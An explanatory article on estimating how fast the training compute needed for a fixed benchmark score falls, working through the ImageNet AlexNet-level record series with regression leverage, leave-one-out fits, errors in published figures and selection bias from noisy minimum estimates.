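# Estimating how fast the compute needed for a fixed AI score falls from a few record-setting models

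## What a low-compute record series is and how it yields a halving time

A low-compute record series is a list of AI models that reached the same benchmark score, each with less training compute than any model before it. Researchers use such lists to estimate how fast AI algorithms improve. Rising scores alone are not enough for this estimate, because developers also train newer models with far more compute, so a higher score may come as much from the extra compute as from a better method. Researchers therefore usually hold the score fixed and track the compute needed to reach it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines one model as more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less training or inference compute. A record series applies the training part of that definition to successive models over several years.

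Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. The analyst needs each model's training compute, score and release date. The slope of a line through the records converts into a halving time, the time it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed score to fall by half.

### From a list of models to a rate

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs to train the final version of a model. For an image classifier the count is fairly simple. The network takes in a picture and produces a guess (the forward pass), then works out how to adjust its internal numbers so that the guess improves (the backward pass). Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the backward pass at about twice the work of the forward pass, which gives

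training compute ≈ 3 × operations per forward pass × training examples × epochs,

where an epoch is one trip through the whole training set. The formula covers the final run only. Abandoned attempts and the search for a good design also use compute, sometimes a great deal, and none of it enters the count.

The target is the fixed benchmark score that a model must reach to enter the comparison, and the candidate models are all the models the analyst knows to have reached it. The analyst sorts the candidates by date and tracks the running minimum, which is the lowest compute used by any candidate so far. The record series consists of the models that lower this minimum.

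Suppose three models reach the same target score. The first, in January 2020, takes 80 units of compute, the second takes 100 units in January 2021, and the third takes 10 units in January 2022. The 2021 model sets no record, so the running minimum stays at 80 for two years and then drops to 10. That drop is three halvings (40, 20, 10) in 24 months, so the halving time is 8 months.

In general, if compute falls by the same fraction every year, then after *t* years it stands at

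C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−ht),

where C₀ is the starting value and *h* the number of halvings per year. On an ordinary chart this is a curve that drops steeply and flattens out. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns it into a straight line,

log₂ C(t) = log₂ C₀ − ht,

with slope −h, and the halving time in months is 12/h. Some analysts prefer powers of ten. One power of ten is 3.32 halvings, so a fall of *b* powers of ten a year means a halving time of about 3.6/b months. Real records never sit exactly on the line, and the analyst fits one by least squares, a procedure in which some points count for much more than others.

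Besides making the trend a straight line, a logarithmic scale helps when a record series spans a large range. If the first model needs 45 times the compute of the last, an ordinary scale squeezes the later records together at the bottom of the chart, and a line fitted there would depend mostly on the first one or two points. A logarithmic scale also suits the errors in compute estimates. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which estimated the training compute of well-known systems, aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. An error of a given factor covers the same distance on a logarithmic chart whether the model is large or small.

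### The image-recognition series of 2012 to 2019

The best-known record series comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI. They used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1.28 million training pictures, and set the target at the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Their target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the correct label is among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of test pictures. This figure is for a modern re-implementation of AlexNet; the original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%.

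Hernandez and Brown took open-source versions of later image classifiers, most of them example models from the PyTorch programming library, and trained them mostly with the suggested settings. For each network, they counted the whole epochs it took to match or beat their AlexNet. They multiplied that number by the images per epoch and by the operations per image, which a software library counted. They did not train EfficientNet-b0 themselves, and its creators supplied the number of epochs.

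Six of the sixteen models compared set records. OpenAI published the dates, compute values and reduction factors on its website; the epochs and operations per picture come from the paper's appendix. A teraflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^16 operations, the work done in a day at 10^12 operations a second.

| Model | Date | Epochs to target | Operations per picture (billions) | Compute (teraflop/s-days) | Reduction factor |
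|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 1, 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 3.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 17, 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 17, 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 3, 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 30, 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 28, 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.069 | 44 |

The ten models outside the table include some good ones. VGG-11 finished training well above AlexNet's accuracy, but it needed about 4.3 teraflop/s-days to reach the target, more than AlexNet. MobileNet v2, from 2018, needed about 0.23, less than the original MobileNet, but ShuffleNet had already reached the target with 0.15.

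Compute fell in different ways across the six records. GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many operations per picture as AlexNet but needed 8 epochs instead of 90. ShuffleNet needed three times as many epochs as GoogLeNet but used a fourteenth of the operations per picture.

The paper's appendix mislabels a column of compute values. It lists AlexNet at 266.1 under the heading "teraflop/s-days", but the values are in units of 10^15 operations. Dividing 266.1 by 86.4 gives the 3.1 teraflop/s-days. The formula printed below the column also omits the factor of 3 for the forward and backward passes, although the values include it: 3 × 90 × 0.77 billion × 1.28 million is 2.66 × 10^17.

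A second discrepancy comes from a counting convention. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts AlexNet at 5.4 teraflop/s-days, not 3.1. Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, which OpenAI counted there as two operations. THOP, the library that Hernandez and Brown used, counts it as one, as the blog post *pytorch count flops* (2019) notes. Either convention works if it is used throughout a series, because doubling every value raises the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Mixing the conventions would create a false step of a factor of two.

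Hernandez and Brown reported that training to AlexNet's level took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. They found that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 16 months, which means the compute needed halved every 16 months, or fell by about 40% a year. A factor of 44 is 5.46 halvings, and spreading them over the seven years between AlexNet and EfficientNet gives 15.4 months each. A least-squares line through all six records gives 15.7 months, which rounds to the published figure. Hernandez and Brown compared their factor of 44 with the factor of 11 that Moore's law, a rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, would have given over the same period.

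They counted operations rather than dollars to keep cheaper hardware out of the result. In DawnBench, a contest they cite, the price of training to a higher ImageNet target fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. Better algorithms account for part of that fall, but so do newer chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware.

The first limitation Hernandez and Brown list is that they had "only ... a small number of algorithmic efficiency data points on a few tasks", and they declined to say how far the trend would continue. OpenAI meant to extend the series and invited outsiders to submit new records to a public list, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020). As of January 2025, the list had not changed since June 1, 2020, and still ended with EfficientNet. The 16-month halving time is a historical figure for one benchmark and does not describe the present rate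 of progress.

### Three quantities that one line may stand for

People use a fitted halving time to measure at least three different things: how fast the least compute anyone has used is falling, how fast the least compute possible is falling, and how fast algorithms improve in general. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

The running minimum directly records the least compute anyone has used to reach the score so far. Scher, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, calls its decline "catch-up" progress, which concerns how long it takes, once somebody has reached a capability, for somebody to reach it with less compute. Release dates, scores and compute estimates are enough to measure this, and it matters to anyone who wants to know how soon a capability comes within reach of smaller budgets. The list of candidate models still has to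 be complete, because a missing low-compute model leaves the running minimum too high from that model's release onward. OpenAI believed that there were records on its own benchmarks that it did not know about.

The least compute possible at the time can be no higher than the record, and in the image series it was probably a good deal lower, because developers tuned most of these networks for final accuracy rather than for reaching 79.1% quickly. When Hernandez and Brown replaced the usual stepwise cuts in the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) with a smooth decline, the measured efficiency of the later models often rose by a factor of two to four. Before that change, many of the models had reached the target at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut, so a minor training setting had determined how much compute they appeared to need.

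AlexNet's value is also uncertain. It reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its creators had stopped training there, the overall gain would have been 30 times instead of 44. Counting only 62 epochs makes progress look slower, while further tuning of the later models would make it look faster, so there is no simple way to adjust the slope for both.

The 31 months between GoogLeNet in September 2014 and MobileNet in April 2017 show how far the two quantities can differ. The running minimum did not move in that time, even though 2015 brought batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range, and residual connections, which let signals skip layers. Hernandez and Brown credit both with a share of the later gains. ResNet-50, a 2015 network with residual connections, missed the record because it was too large for such a modest target. It needed about 1.4 teraflop/s-days,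 twice GoogLeNet's 0.71. Hernandez and Brown also tried a smaller version and found it 2.1 times as efficient as ResNet-50, so it needed about 0.65, just under GoogLeNet's figure. They took the recipe for shrinking it from the 2019 EfficientNet paper, but researchers could have tried a smaller network without that recipe. This suggests that a new record was possible in 2015 and that the flat stretch partly reflects what people chose to train.

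The general rate of algorithmic progress, across tasks, scores and model sizes, is even harder to measure because nobody observes it. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, researchers usually estimate it as the improvement left over after accounting for growth in compute, much as economists estimate productivity. A single record series can give a very different rate from any such average, partly because of the target chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used a statistical model of many ImageNet systems to estimate halving times for different targets. They got 7.7 months for 60% top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's single best guess, and 0.67 months for 88%. Early models could already reach an easy target with a little more compute, so later methods have less compute to save.

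The rate also depends on the task and the size of the models. Hernandez and Brown found that one translation target took 61 times less compute after only three years. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested innovations from 2012 to 2023 and could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. They attribute much of the gap to innovations that save more compute the larger the training run. If that is right, no single rate applies at every scale. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible, and estimated a gain of about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held constant. Anson Ho's personal best guess for language models overall, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is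 around 10 times a year.

Low-compute models can also improve quickly while the best models depend mainly on using more compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the least compute needed to reach a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, has fallen rapidly. It attributes most of the top models' performance to their compute and only a modest part to algorithmic advances that developers share.

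A record series also omits any progress made before the first model reached the target, so the 44-fold gain excludes the advances that made AlexNet possible. Earlier methods might have needed enormous amounts of compute to reach 79.1%, if they could have reached it at all. Hernandez and Brown thought this omitted gain was probably larger than the measured one, and argued that the arrival of a new capability might by itself represent a gain of 100-fold or more.

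## How much one model can move the fitted rate

A least-squares line through the six AlexNet-level records gives a halving time of 15.7 months. Leaving out any one of the six keeps the halving time between 15.3 and 16.8 months. Errors in the compute values of the first and last models can move it outside that range, and both values depend on training choices.

The slopes, leverages and alternative halving times below are separate calculations from Hernandez and Brown's compute values and the dates on OpenAI's website.

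### Fitting the line to six records

An analyst using least squares looks for the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. To find it, write each date as *t*, the number of years since AlexNet's date of June 1, 2012, and each compute value as *y*, its logarithm to base 2. The six dates average t̄ = 4.22 years, which falls in August 2016. The six logarithms average ȳ = −1.73, which corresponds to 0.30 teraflop/s-days. The best line always passes through this average point, so only the slope is left to work out:

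slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

| Model | t | y | t − t̄ | (t − t̄)² | (t − t̄)(y − ȳ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.00 | 1.63 | −4.22 | 17.81 | −14.17 |
| GoogLeNet | 2.29 | −0.49 | −1.93 | 3.71 | −2.37 |
| MobileNet | 4.88 | −1.84 | 0.66 | 0.43 | −0.07 |
| ShuffleNet | 5.09 | −2.74 | 0.87 | 0.75 | −0.88 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 6.08 | −3.06 | 1.86 | 3.45 | −2.48 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 6.99 | −3.86 | 2.77 | 7.65 | −5.90 |
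| Sum (before rounding) | | | | 33.81 | −25.87 |

The slope is −25.87/33.81 = −0.765, so compute halved 0.765 times a year, or once every 12/0.765 = 15.7 months. The paper's appendix lists most of the compute values to more digits, and using those gives 0.760 halvings a year and a halving time of 15.8 months. Both halving times round to the published 16 months.

AlexNet and EfficientNet alone gave a halving time of 15.4 months, so the four records between them change the estimate by only about 0.3 months. AlexNet alone contributes more than half of each sum in the table, which is why the endpoints affect the fitted rate so much.

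The table also shows how an error in one model's compute would affect the slope. Doubling a model's compute adds 1 to its *y* and changes the slope by (t − t̄)/33.81. MobileNet's date is close to the average, so doubling its compute makes the line less steep by 0.02 halvings a year and lengthens the halving time from 15.7 to 16.1 months. Doubling AlexNet's compute makes the line steeper by 0.125 halvings a year and shortens the halving time to 13.5 months.

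### Leverage and influence

Leverage puts a number on the pull that a point gets from its date. For a straight line through *n* points it is

h = 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)².

AlexNet's leverage is 1/6 + 17.81/33.81 = 0.69, and EfficientNet's is 1/6 + 7.65/33.81 = 0.39. If AlexNet's compute estimate doubled, the fitted line at AlexNet's date would rise by 0.69 of a doubling. Leverages always add up to the number of fitted quantities, which is two for a line (its height and slope), so the average leverage of the six points is one third.

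Penn State's *Influential Points*, a chapter of course notes on regression, describes two rules of thumb for spotting points with unusually high leverage. A common one flags any point with more than three times the average leverage, and a stricter one flags any point with more than twice the average. With six points, three times the average is 1, which no leverage can exceed, so the first rule cannot flag any of them. Twice the average is 0.67, and AlexNet's leverage is just above that.

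A point's influence on the fitted line depends on its leverage, which is set by the dates alone, and on how far it lies from the line that the other points would give. A high-leverage point close to that line therefore changes the result little. *Unusual and Influential Data*, a set of University of Georgia lecture notes, gives the rough formula influence = leverage × discrepancy. Penn State's notes include two examples that each add one distant point to the same 20 data points, whose slope is 5.12. Adding a point that has leverage 0.36 and roughly follows the trend lowers the slope only to 4.93. Adding one that has slightly less leverage, 0.31, but lies far below the trend lowers it to 3.32.

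### Leaving out one model at a time

The most direct way to measure influence is to remove a model and fit the line again. The new slope also follows from the old one by a formula. If *b* is the slope of the full fit and *e* is the model's vertical distance from the full line, then

slope without the model = b − (t − t̄)e / [(1 − h) Σ(t − t̄)²].

For AlexNet, *e* is 0.128 and the slope changes from −0.765 to −0.713, which is a halving time of 16.8 months.

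| Model left out | Leverage | Its compute, compared with the six-point line | Halving time without it (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.69 | 9% above | 16.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.28 | 15% below | 15.3 |
| MobileNet | 0.18 | 31% above | 15.5 |
| ShuffleNet | 0.19 | 21% below | 15.9 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 0.27 | 6% above | 15.5 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 0.39 | 1% below | 15.7 |

MobileNet lies furthest from the line but has the least leverage, so dropping it hardly changes the fitted rate. Dropping EfficientNet changes the rate even less, although it has the second-highest leverage, because it falls almost exactly where the earlier records predict. A line fitted to those five records and extended to May 2019 gives 0.070 teraflop/s-days, and EfficientNet used 0.069.

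AlexNet is also close to the line, at 9%, but only because it has pulled the line towards itself. A line fitted to the other five records and extended back to June 2012 gives 2.3 teraflop/s-days, and AlexNet's 3.1 is a third higher. The University of Georgia notes warn that points with high leverage tend to end up close to the line because they force it to pass near them. A small distance from the line is therefore poor evidence that such a point's value is right.

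The same notes give an example of one wrong value distorting a fit. Researchers recorded the measured and self-reported weights of 183 people who exercised regularly, but someone mistakenly entered one woman's measured weight as 166 kilograms. That entry had a leverage of 0.71, about the same as AlexNet's, against an average of 0.02. In the fit to the uncorrected data, light women appeared to overstate their weight and heavy women to understate it, while men appeared to report theirs without bias. After the correction, the difference between men and women almost vanished.

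Removing a model shows how the fitted line changes without it, but not how the line would change if the model's compute value were corrected. Removing EfficientNet could leave the line unchanged even if its compute value were wrong. Its agreement with the earlier trend would then be a coincidence, and correcting the value would move the estimate away from 15.7 months.

Removing one record at a time also understates the effect of an incomplete list, because it keeps the other five records fixed. If Hernandez and Brown had never tested GoogLeNet, two models not on the list would have set records: ResNet-18, released in December 2015, at about 1.1 teraflop/s-days, and SqueezeNet, released in February 2016, at about 0.85. A line through the resulting seven records has a halving time of 14.3 months, which is outside the range in the table.

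One point can also hide another's effect on the fit. With AlexNet and EfficientNet both removed, the remaining four records give a halving time of 17.5 months. This is further from the full fit than the result of removing any single model, though the four records cover less than four years.

### AlexNet's 90 epochs

AlexNet was just short of the target score at epoch 62 of 90. Stopping it there would lower its compute from 3.1 to 2.1 teraflop/s-days and the overall gain from 44 times to 30 times. The halving time fitted to the six points would rise from 15.7 to 17.2 months.

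Giving AlexNet a value of 2.1 moves the line more than dropping it does. A line fitted to the other five records passes through 2.3 in June 2012, so including AlexNet at 2.1 pulls the early end of the line slightly below that.

The shorter run is worth taking seriously because the target is AlexNet's own final accuracy. AlexNet's compute therefore includes the slow last stretch of its training, in which accuracy hardly improves, while most later models pass 79.1% on the way to something higher and their compute is counted only up to that point. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the training schedule only for the later networks and kept AlexNet's original tenfold cut in the learning rate every 30 epochs. Epoch 62 comes just after the second cut, at epoch 60, so much of the 28-epoch difference may depend on when that cut came.

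Hernandez and Brown understood that their re-implementation of AlexNet started from better initial settings than the 2012 original, so the original may have needed more compute to reach the same accuracy. A higher value for AlexNet would make the line steeper and the halving time shorter, but they did not estimate by how much.

Mixing the two counting conventions could distort the fitted rate more than any of these choices. An analyst who put OpenAI's earlier figure of 5.4 teraflop/s-days in AlexNet's row and left the other five values alone would get a halving time of 13.9 months, even though the six networks were the same.

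### EfficientNet's four epochs

EfficientNet-b0 uses 2.8 times as many operations per picture as ShuffleNet v2, the previous record holder. It takes the record only because it needs 4 epochs instead of 20, and the figure of 4 came from its creators.

The four epochs also come from a modified training run. Networks of this family normally begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs gradually from zero. *MnasNet* (2018), which describes EfficientNet's predecessor, gives the warm-up as five epochs, so a network on that schedule would still be warming up at epoch four. Mingxing Tan, one of EfficientNet's creators, ran an experiment with a one-epoch warm-up for the efficiency comparison. This is reasonable when the aim is to reach a modest target quickly, and the smooth schedule gave the other later models a similar advantage, but the four-epoch figure does not describe the published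 recipe.

EfficientNet was trained for only four epochs, so one epoch more or less changes its compute by a quarter, compared with about 1% for AlexNet. The six-point halving time would be 16.2 months with five EfficientNet epochs, 16.7 with six, and 17.2 with seven. With seven epochs, EfficientNet would still use less compute than ShuffleNet v2, but only by about 3%.

At eight epochs, EfficientNet would need 0.14 teraflop/s-days, more than ShuffleNet v2's 0.12, so it would not set a record. The analyst would remove it from the series, and the halving time would return to 15.7 months. Keeping it in the fit at 0.14 would give 17.6 months. The record rule therefore makes a large error in the last model harder to detect than a small one.

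Fitting only record-setting models also leaves out any time after the last record. If EfficientNet had not set a record, the list would have ended with ShuffleNet v2 in June 2018, and the fit would have ignored the next eleven months without an improvement. Spreading ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain over the whole period to May 2019 gives a halving time of about 18 months.

EfficientNet also differs from the hand-designed networks before it because it came from an architecture search, in which a program trains and compares many candidate networks (Tan and Le, 2019, *EfficientNet*). The search rewarded accuracy and penalised operations per picture. It used the same set of possible designs as *MnasNet*, whose search trained about 8,000 candidates for five epochs each and took 4.5 days on 64 of Google's TPUv2 devices.

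Such a search takes far more compute than the final training run. If the search for EfficientNet was about as large, it trained candidates for 40,000 epochs in total, ten thousand times the four in the record. If those candidates also used about as many operations as the winner, the search took roughly 690 teraflop/s-days, over 200 times AlexNet's training run. *ScaleNet* (2022) cites a higher, second-hand estimate of at least 91,000 TPU hours for the EfficientNet-b0 search and gives the same number for the *MnasNet* search. That is about 13 times the 4.5 days on 64 devices, which come to about 6,900 device-hours.

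Whether to count the search depends on what the analyst wants to measure. Finding the network from scratch required the search, but everyone who trained EfficientNet afterwards could use the result without repeating it. Tan and Le enlarged the same base network into seven bigger ones. The earlier records also took development work, including abandoned designs and human effort, so adding only EfficientNet's would bias the comparison against it. Hernandez and Brown listed as a limitation the growing gap between the resources used in final runs and those used in development as a whole.

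Even the final run does not isolate the effect of a better architecture. Tan and Le credit their results partly to training settings made for EfficientNet, including a different optimiser (the rule that turns errors into adjustments) and automatic alteration of the training pictures. Hernandez and Brown trained the other networks mostly with one standard recipe. The step from ShuffleNet v2 to EfficientNet still counts as algorithmic progress if "algorithms" covers everything about the training method, but it is a poor measure of what architecture search achieved.

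These doubts about the search affect the fitted rate less than the epoch count does. An analyst who excludes EfficientNet because of them loses the last record but still gets 15.7 months.

### A series with only two points

Hernandez and Brown also looked at a harder target, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50. This series has two members, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-b1, a somewhat larger version of b0. A line fitted to two points passes exactly through both, so the fit cannot reveal a mistake in either. Each point has a leverage of 1, and removing one leaves too few points to fit a line.

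The published figures contain mistakes. The paper's table lists a 10-fold gain over 4 years and a halving time of 17 months. But a 10-fold gain is 3.32 halvings, which over 48 months gives a halving time of 14.4 months.

OpenAI's website adds a further inconsistency. It puts ResNet-50 at 17 teraflop/s-days and EfficientNet-b1 at 0.75, a ratio of about 23, and prints a reduction factor of 10 beside them. The value for EfficientNet-b1 looks too low. Its creators reported 71 epochs, again with the one-epoch warm-up, and Tan and Le list 0.70 billion operations per picture. The usual formula then gives

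3 × 71 × 0.70 billion × 1.28 million = 1.9 × 10^17 operations,

or 2.2 teraflop/s-days. Without the factor of 3 for the forward and backward passes the result is 0.74, so somebody probably left that factor out.

ResNet-50's compute depends on which training run one counts. In Hernandez and Brown's standard recipe, it trains for 90 epochs at 3.86 billion operations per image, for a total of 15.4 teraflop/s-days. Their own copy finished at 92.8%, so it needed at least the full run. Dividing 15.4 by 2.2 gives a sevenfold gain, which over four years is a halving time of 17.1 months, matching the printed 17.

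*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced ResNet, reports a longer training run of up to 600,000 steps of 256 pictures, or about 120 epochs. At that length, ResNet-50 needs 20.6 teraflop/s-days and the gain is 9.3 times, close to the published figure of 10. The published 10 times and 17 months may therefore come from two different counts.

The dates are also inconsistent. OpenAI's website dates ResNet-50 to January 10, 2015, but the ResNet paper came out in December 2015. OpenAI's data file also puts three translation models in January, although their papers appeared in September 2014, September 2016 and June 2017. The months were probably lost when somebody entered or converted the dates. Hernandez and Brown give the interval between ResNet and EfficientNet as four years when they compare training compute, and as three and a half years when they compare the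 compute needed to run the finished networks. The release dates support three and a half years.

The halving time, in months, depends on which gain and which period one accepts:

| Gain | Four years, as in the paper | From January 2015, as on the website | From December 2015, the actual release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times, recalculated with 90 epochs for ResNet-50 | 17.1 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| 10 times, as printed | 14.4 | 15.8 | 12.5 |
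| 23 times, from the website's compute values | 10.7 | 11.7 | 9.2 |

The longest halving time is twice the shortest. The best-supported figure is 14.8 months, because it uses the real release date and the same counting rule for both networks. It still depends heavily on one model, and would be 23 months if EfficientNet-b1 had needed twice the compute. In the six-point fit, doubling EfficientNet-b0's compute raises the halving time only from 15.7 to 17.6 months.

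Hernandez and Brown had worried that the rate would depend strongly on the accuracy level, and they were surprised that the two halving times, 16 and 17 months, were so close. The two figures support each other less than they seem to, because both series end on the same day with networks from the same family and rely on epoch counts from the same people with the same shortened warm-up. If that warm-up makes EfficientNet look unusually efficient, it shortens both halving times. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates, which draw on many more ImageNet systems, differ more than tenfold between accuracy targets.

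## How choosing the lowest noisy estimate biases the series

EfficientNet-b0 ends the AlexNet-level series because its compute estimate is the lowest of the sixteen that Hernandez and Brown compared. A model can have the lowest estimate because it needs little compute or because the estimate is too low, and the compute values alone are not enough to tell which.

On a logarithmic scale, each compute estimate is the true value plus noise. Errors in the two directions would roughly cancel in a list of all the candidate models, but a record series has a selection bias toward low estimates. A model whose estimate is too high usually fails to set a record and drops out of the fit. A model whose estimate is too low is more likely to get in, and its value then remains the running minimum until a later estimate falls below it. Databases of language models do contain wrong entries, and in the worst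 case one entry that is far too low can block real records for years.

The problem is clearest when a new record is only slightly lower than the old one. ShuffleNet v2 took the record from ShuffleNet with 16% less compute. If each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, the ranking of these two models would be little better than chance.

### Sixteen equal models

The bias is easiest to calculate when there is no progress at all. Suppose that *n* models need exactly the same compute and that their estimates scatter around the true value in a bell curve (a normal distribution) on the logarithmic scale. Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007), in *Evolution of Athletic Records*, give a formula for the lowest value to expect:

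expected minimum = n ∫ x φ(x) [1 − Φ(x)]ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and 1 − Φ(x) is the chance that another estimate lies above *x*. The bracket is therefore the chance that all the other *n* − 1 estimates are higher, and the factor *n* accounts for the fact that any of the models could be the lowest. For two models, the lowest estimate is on average 1/√π, or 0.56, standard deviations below the mean.

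For larger groups, Gembris and colleagues give the approximation 0.818 + 0.574 ln ln n + 0.349 (ln ln n)². They report an error below 0.06% for groups of up to 100. It is accurate for 8 and 16 models but too high for two, where it gives 0.65, so the exact values are safer for very short series.

In the table below, noise of a factor of two means that one standard deviation is one doubling, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between half and twice the true value.

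| Number of equal models | Expected lowest estimate (standard deviations below the mean) | Apparent gain with noise of a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.0 times |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.7 times |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| 32 | 2.07 | 4.2 times |

The first model's estimate is right on average, because it wasn't selected from several. By the sixteenth model, the running minimum has fallen by an expected 1.77 halvings, an apparent gain of about 3.4 times (2^1.77). If the sixteen models came out over seven years, an analyst comparing the first and last points would report a halving time of about four years, even though no model was better than any other. Nearly half of the fall comes with the second and third models, so the chart would appear to show fast progress that later slowed.

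Among equal models, the *k*-th sets a record with probability 1/k, since each of the first *k* is equally likely to have the lowest estimate. The expected number of records among sixteen models is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16, or 3.4. Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2017), in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series*, note that this holds whatever the shape of the noise, and they give the full distribution. For sixteen models, the number of records has a standard deviation of 1.3 and is six or more about 6% of the time.

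The image-recognition series has six records among sixteen models, which is only modest evidence of progress. The 44-fold fall in compute is much better evidence. If all sixteen models really needed the same compute, noise would produce a fall that large on average only if it were a factor of about 8.5.

### Records without better athletes

Gembris and colleagues developed their formula to find out how many sports records reflect better athletes. They treated each year's best result as an independent draw from an unchanging bell curve. They took the mean and spread from one period and predicted the best result of the next, assuming nobody improved.

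Their first test used men's winning results in 22 disciplines at the German championships. In the 100 metres, the average winning time from 1973 to 1984 was 10.35 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The formula predicts a best time of 10.15 seconds for the following twelve years, and the actual best was 10.16. The average winning time in those years was still 10.35. The best result fell clearly outside the predicted range in only four disciplines: the discus, the 110 metre hurdles and the two walking events. All four results were better than predicted.

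World results were different. Gembris and colleagues used the years 1980 to 1989 to predict the best result of the next decade in 19 disciplines. Eleven results were more than two standard deviations from the prediction, although two of them, in the discus and the hammer, were worse than predicted. They found true improvement in 20 to 50% of the world-record disciplines. The 5 kilometre run had clearly improved, but chance alone could explain the world record in the 110 metre hurdles.

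AI compute records differ from athletics records because they rest on estimates. A sprinter who runs 10.16 seconds on a lucky day really did run that time, even though the record exaggerates how good the sprinter is. If the compute estimate for an AI model is too low, the model never used so little compute, and the record it appears to set may never have happened.

### How large the noise is

The apparent gain depends strongly on the size of the noise. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of AI models, sorts estimates into three grades and gives a 90% interval for each. If the errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations in each direction. The last two columns below are calculated on that basis.

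| Grade | 90% interval | One standard deviation | Apparent gain from sixteen equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | factor of 1.9 | 3.3 times |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | factor of 4.1 | 12 times |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | factor of 8.1 | 40 times |

Sixteen speculative estimates could thus show nearly the same gain as the whole image-recognition series, even if there had been no progress. A model's compute may be better known than its grade suggests, because Epoch AI bases the grade on whichever is least certain of the training compute, number of parameters and dataset size. An estimate counts as confident even if the analyst has to guess how fully a developer used its chips, provided the guess falls in the usual range of 30 to 50%. The estimate for GPT-4, which relies on second-hand reports, is speculative.

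Hernandez and Brown counted the operations in their own training runs, so they knew the compute used much more accurately than this. The noise is larger if the aim is to learn how much compute each network needs when trained sensibly, because a training setting that happens to suit one network then counts as an error. The smoother learning-rate schedule often made networks two to four times as efficient. Equal gains would not have changed which networks set records, but a network that gained a factor of four improved by twice as much as one that gained a factor of two, so noise of up to about a factor of two is reasonable for this purpose.

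The schedule change also shows why selection bias cannot account for every error. Choosing the lowest estimate creates bias only when errors differ between models, so it cannot explain an error they all share. An error shared by most of the records can still change the slope of the fitted line. If the four records between AlexNet and EfficientNet had each needed twice as much compute without the smoother schedule, the fitted halving time would be 16.6 months instead of 15.7. If they had needed four times as much, it would be 17.7 months.

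### Why the slope can be right when the level is wrong

A bias of the same factor in every record leaves the halving time unchanged, as does a counting convention used throughout a series. Selection distorts the slope only if the bias changes over time. It is therefore useful to track the offset, which is the distance between the running minimum and the true compute of the newest model.

Without progress, the offset keeps growing as more models are added. Progress limits this growth because older models become less likely to hold the record. The fitted rate for the image series is 0.765 halvings a year, so a three-year-old model is 2.3 halvings behind a new one. If the noise has a standard deviation of a factor of two, or one halving, the older model's estimate would have to be off by more than two standard deviations to match the new model's true value. Only recent models have a realistic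 chance of holding the record, so the offset stays constant if the number of recent models does.

Ballerini and Resnick (1987), in *Records in the presence of a linear trend*, studied records in a series that combines a steady trend with noise whose statistical properties do not change. They proved limit theorems for the rate, times and values of the records, and illustrated them with 400 and 800 metre races. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, explains that in such a series the share of new entries that set records settles at a constant if the noise has a finite mean. Borovkov (1999), in *On records and related processes for sequences with trends*, derived limiting distributions for the waiting times between records and the size of each improvement.

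The limits are hard to calculate for most kinds of noise. An exception is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, here with its longer tail on the low-compute side. Let each new model truly need *c* halvings less compute than the one before, and let *b* be the width of the noise (its standard deviation is 1.28*b*). Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, gives the long-run share of models that set records as

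P = 1 − e^(−c/b).

The same distribution yields the offset. The newest model counts as one full competitor, the one before it as e^(−c/b) of a competitor, the one before that as e^(−2c/b), and so on. After *n* models the effective number of competitors is

N = 1 + e^(−c/b) + e^(−2c/b) + … + e^(−(n−1)c/b),

and the expected offset is b ln N. Without progress, *c* is zero and every model counts fully, so *N* keeps growing. With progress, *N* levels off at 1/P.

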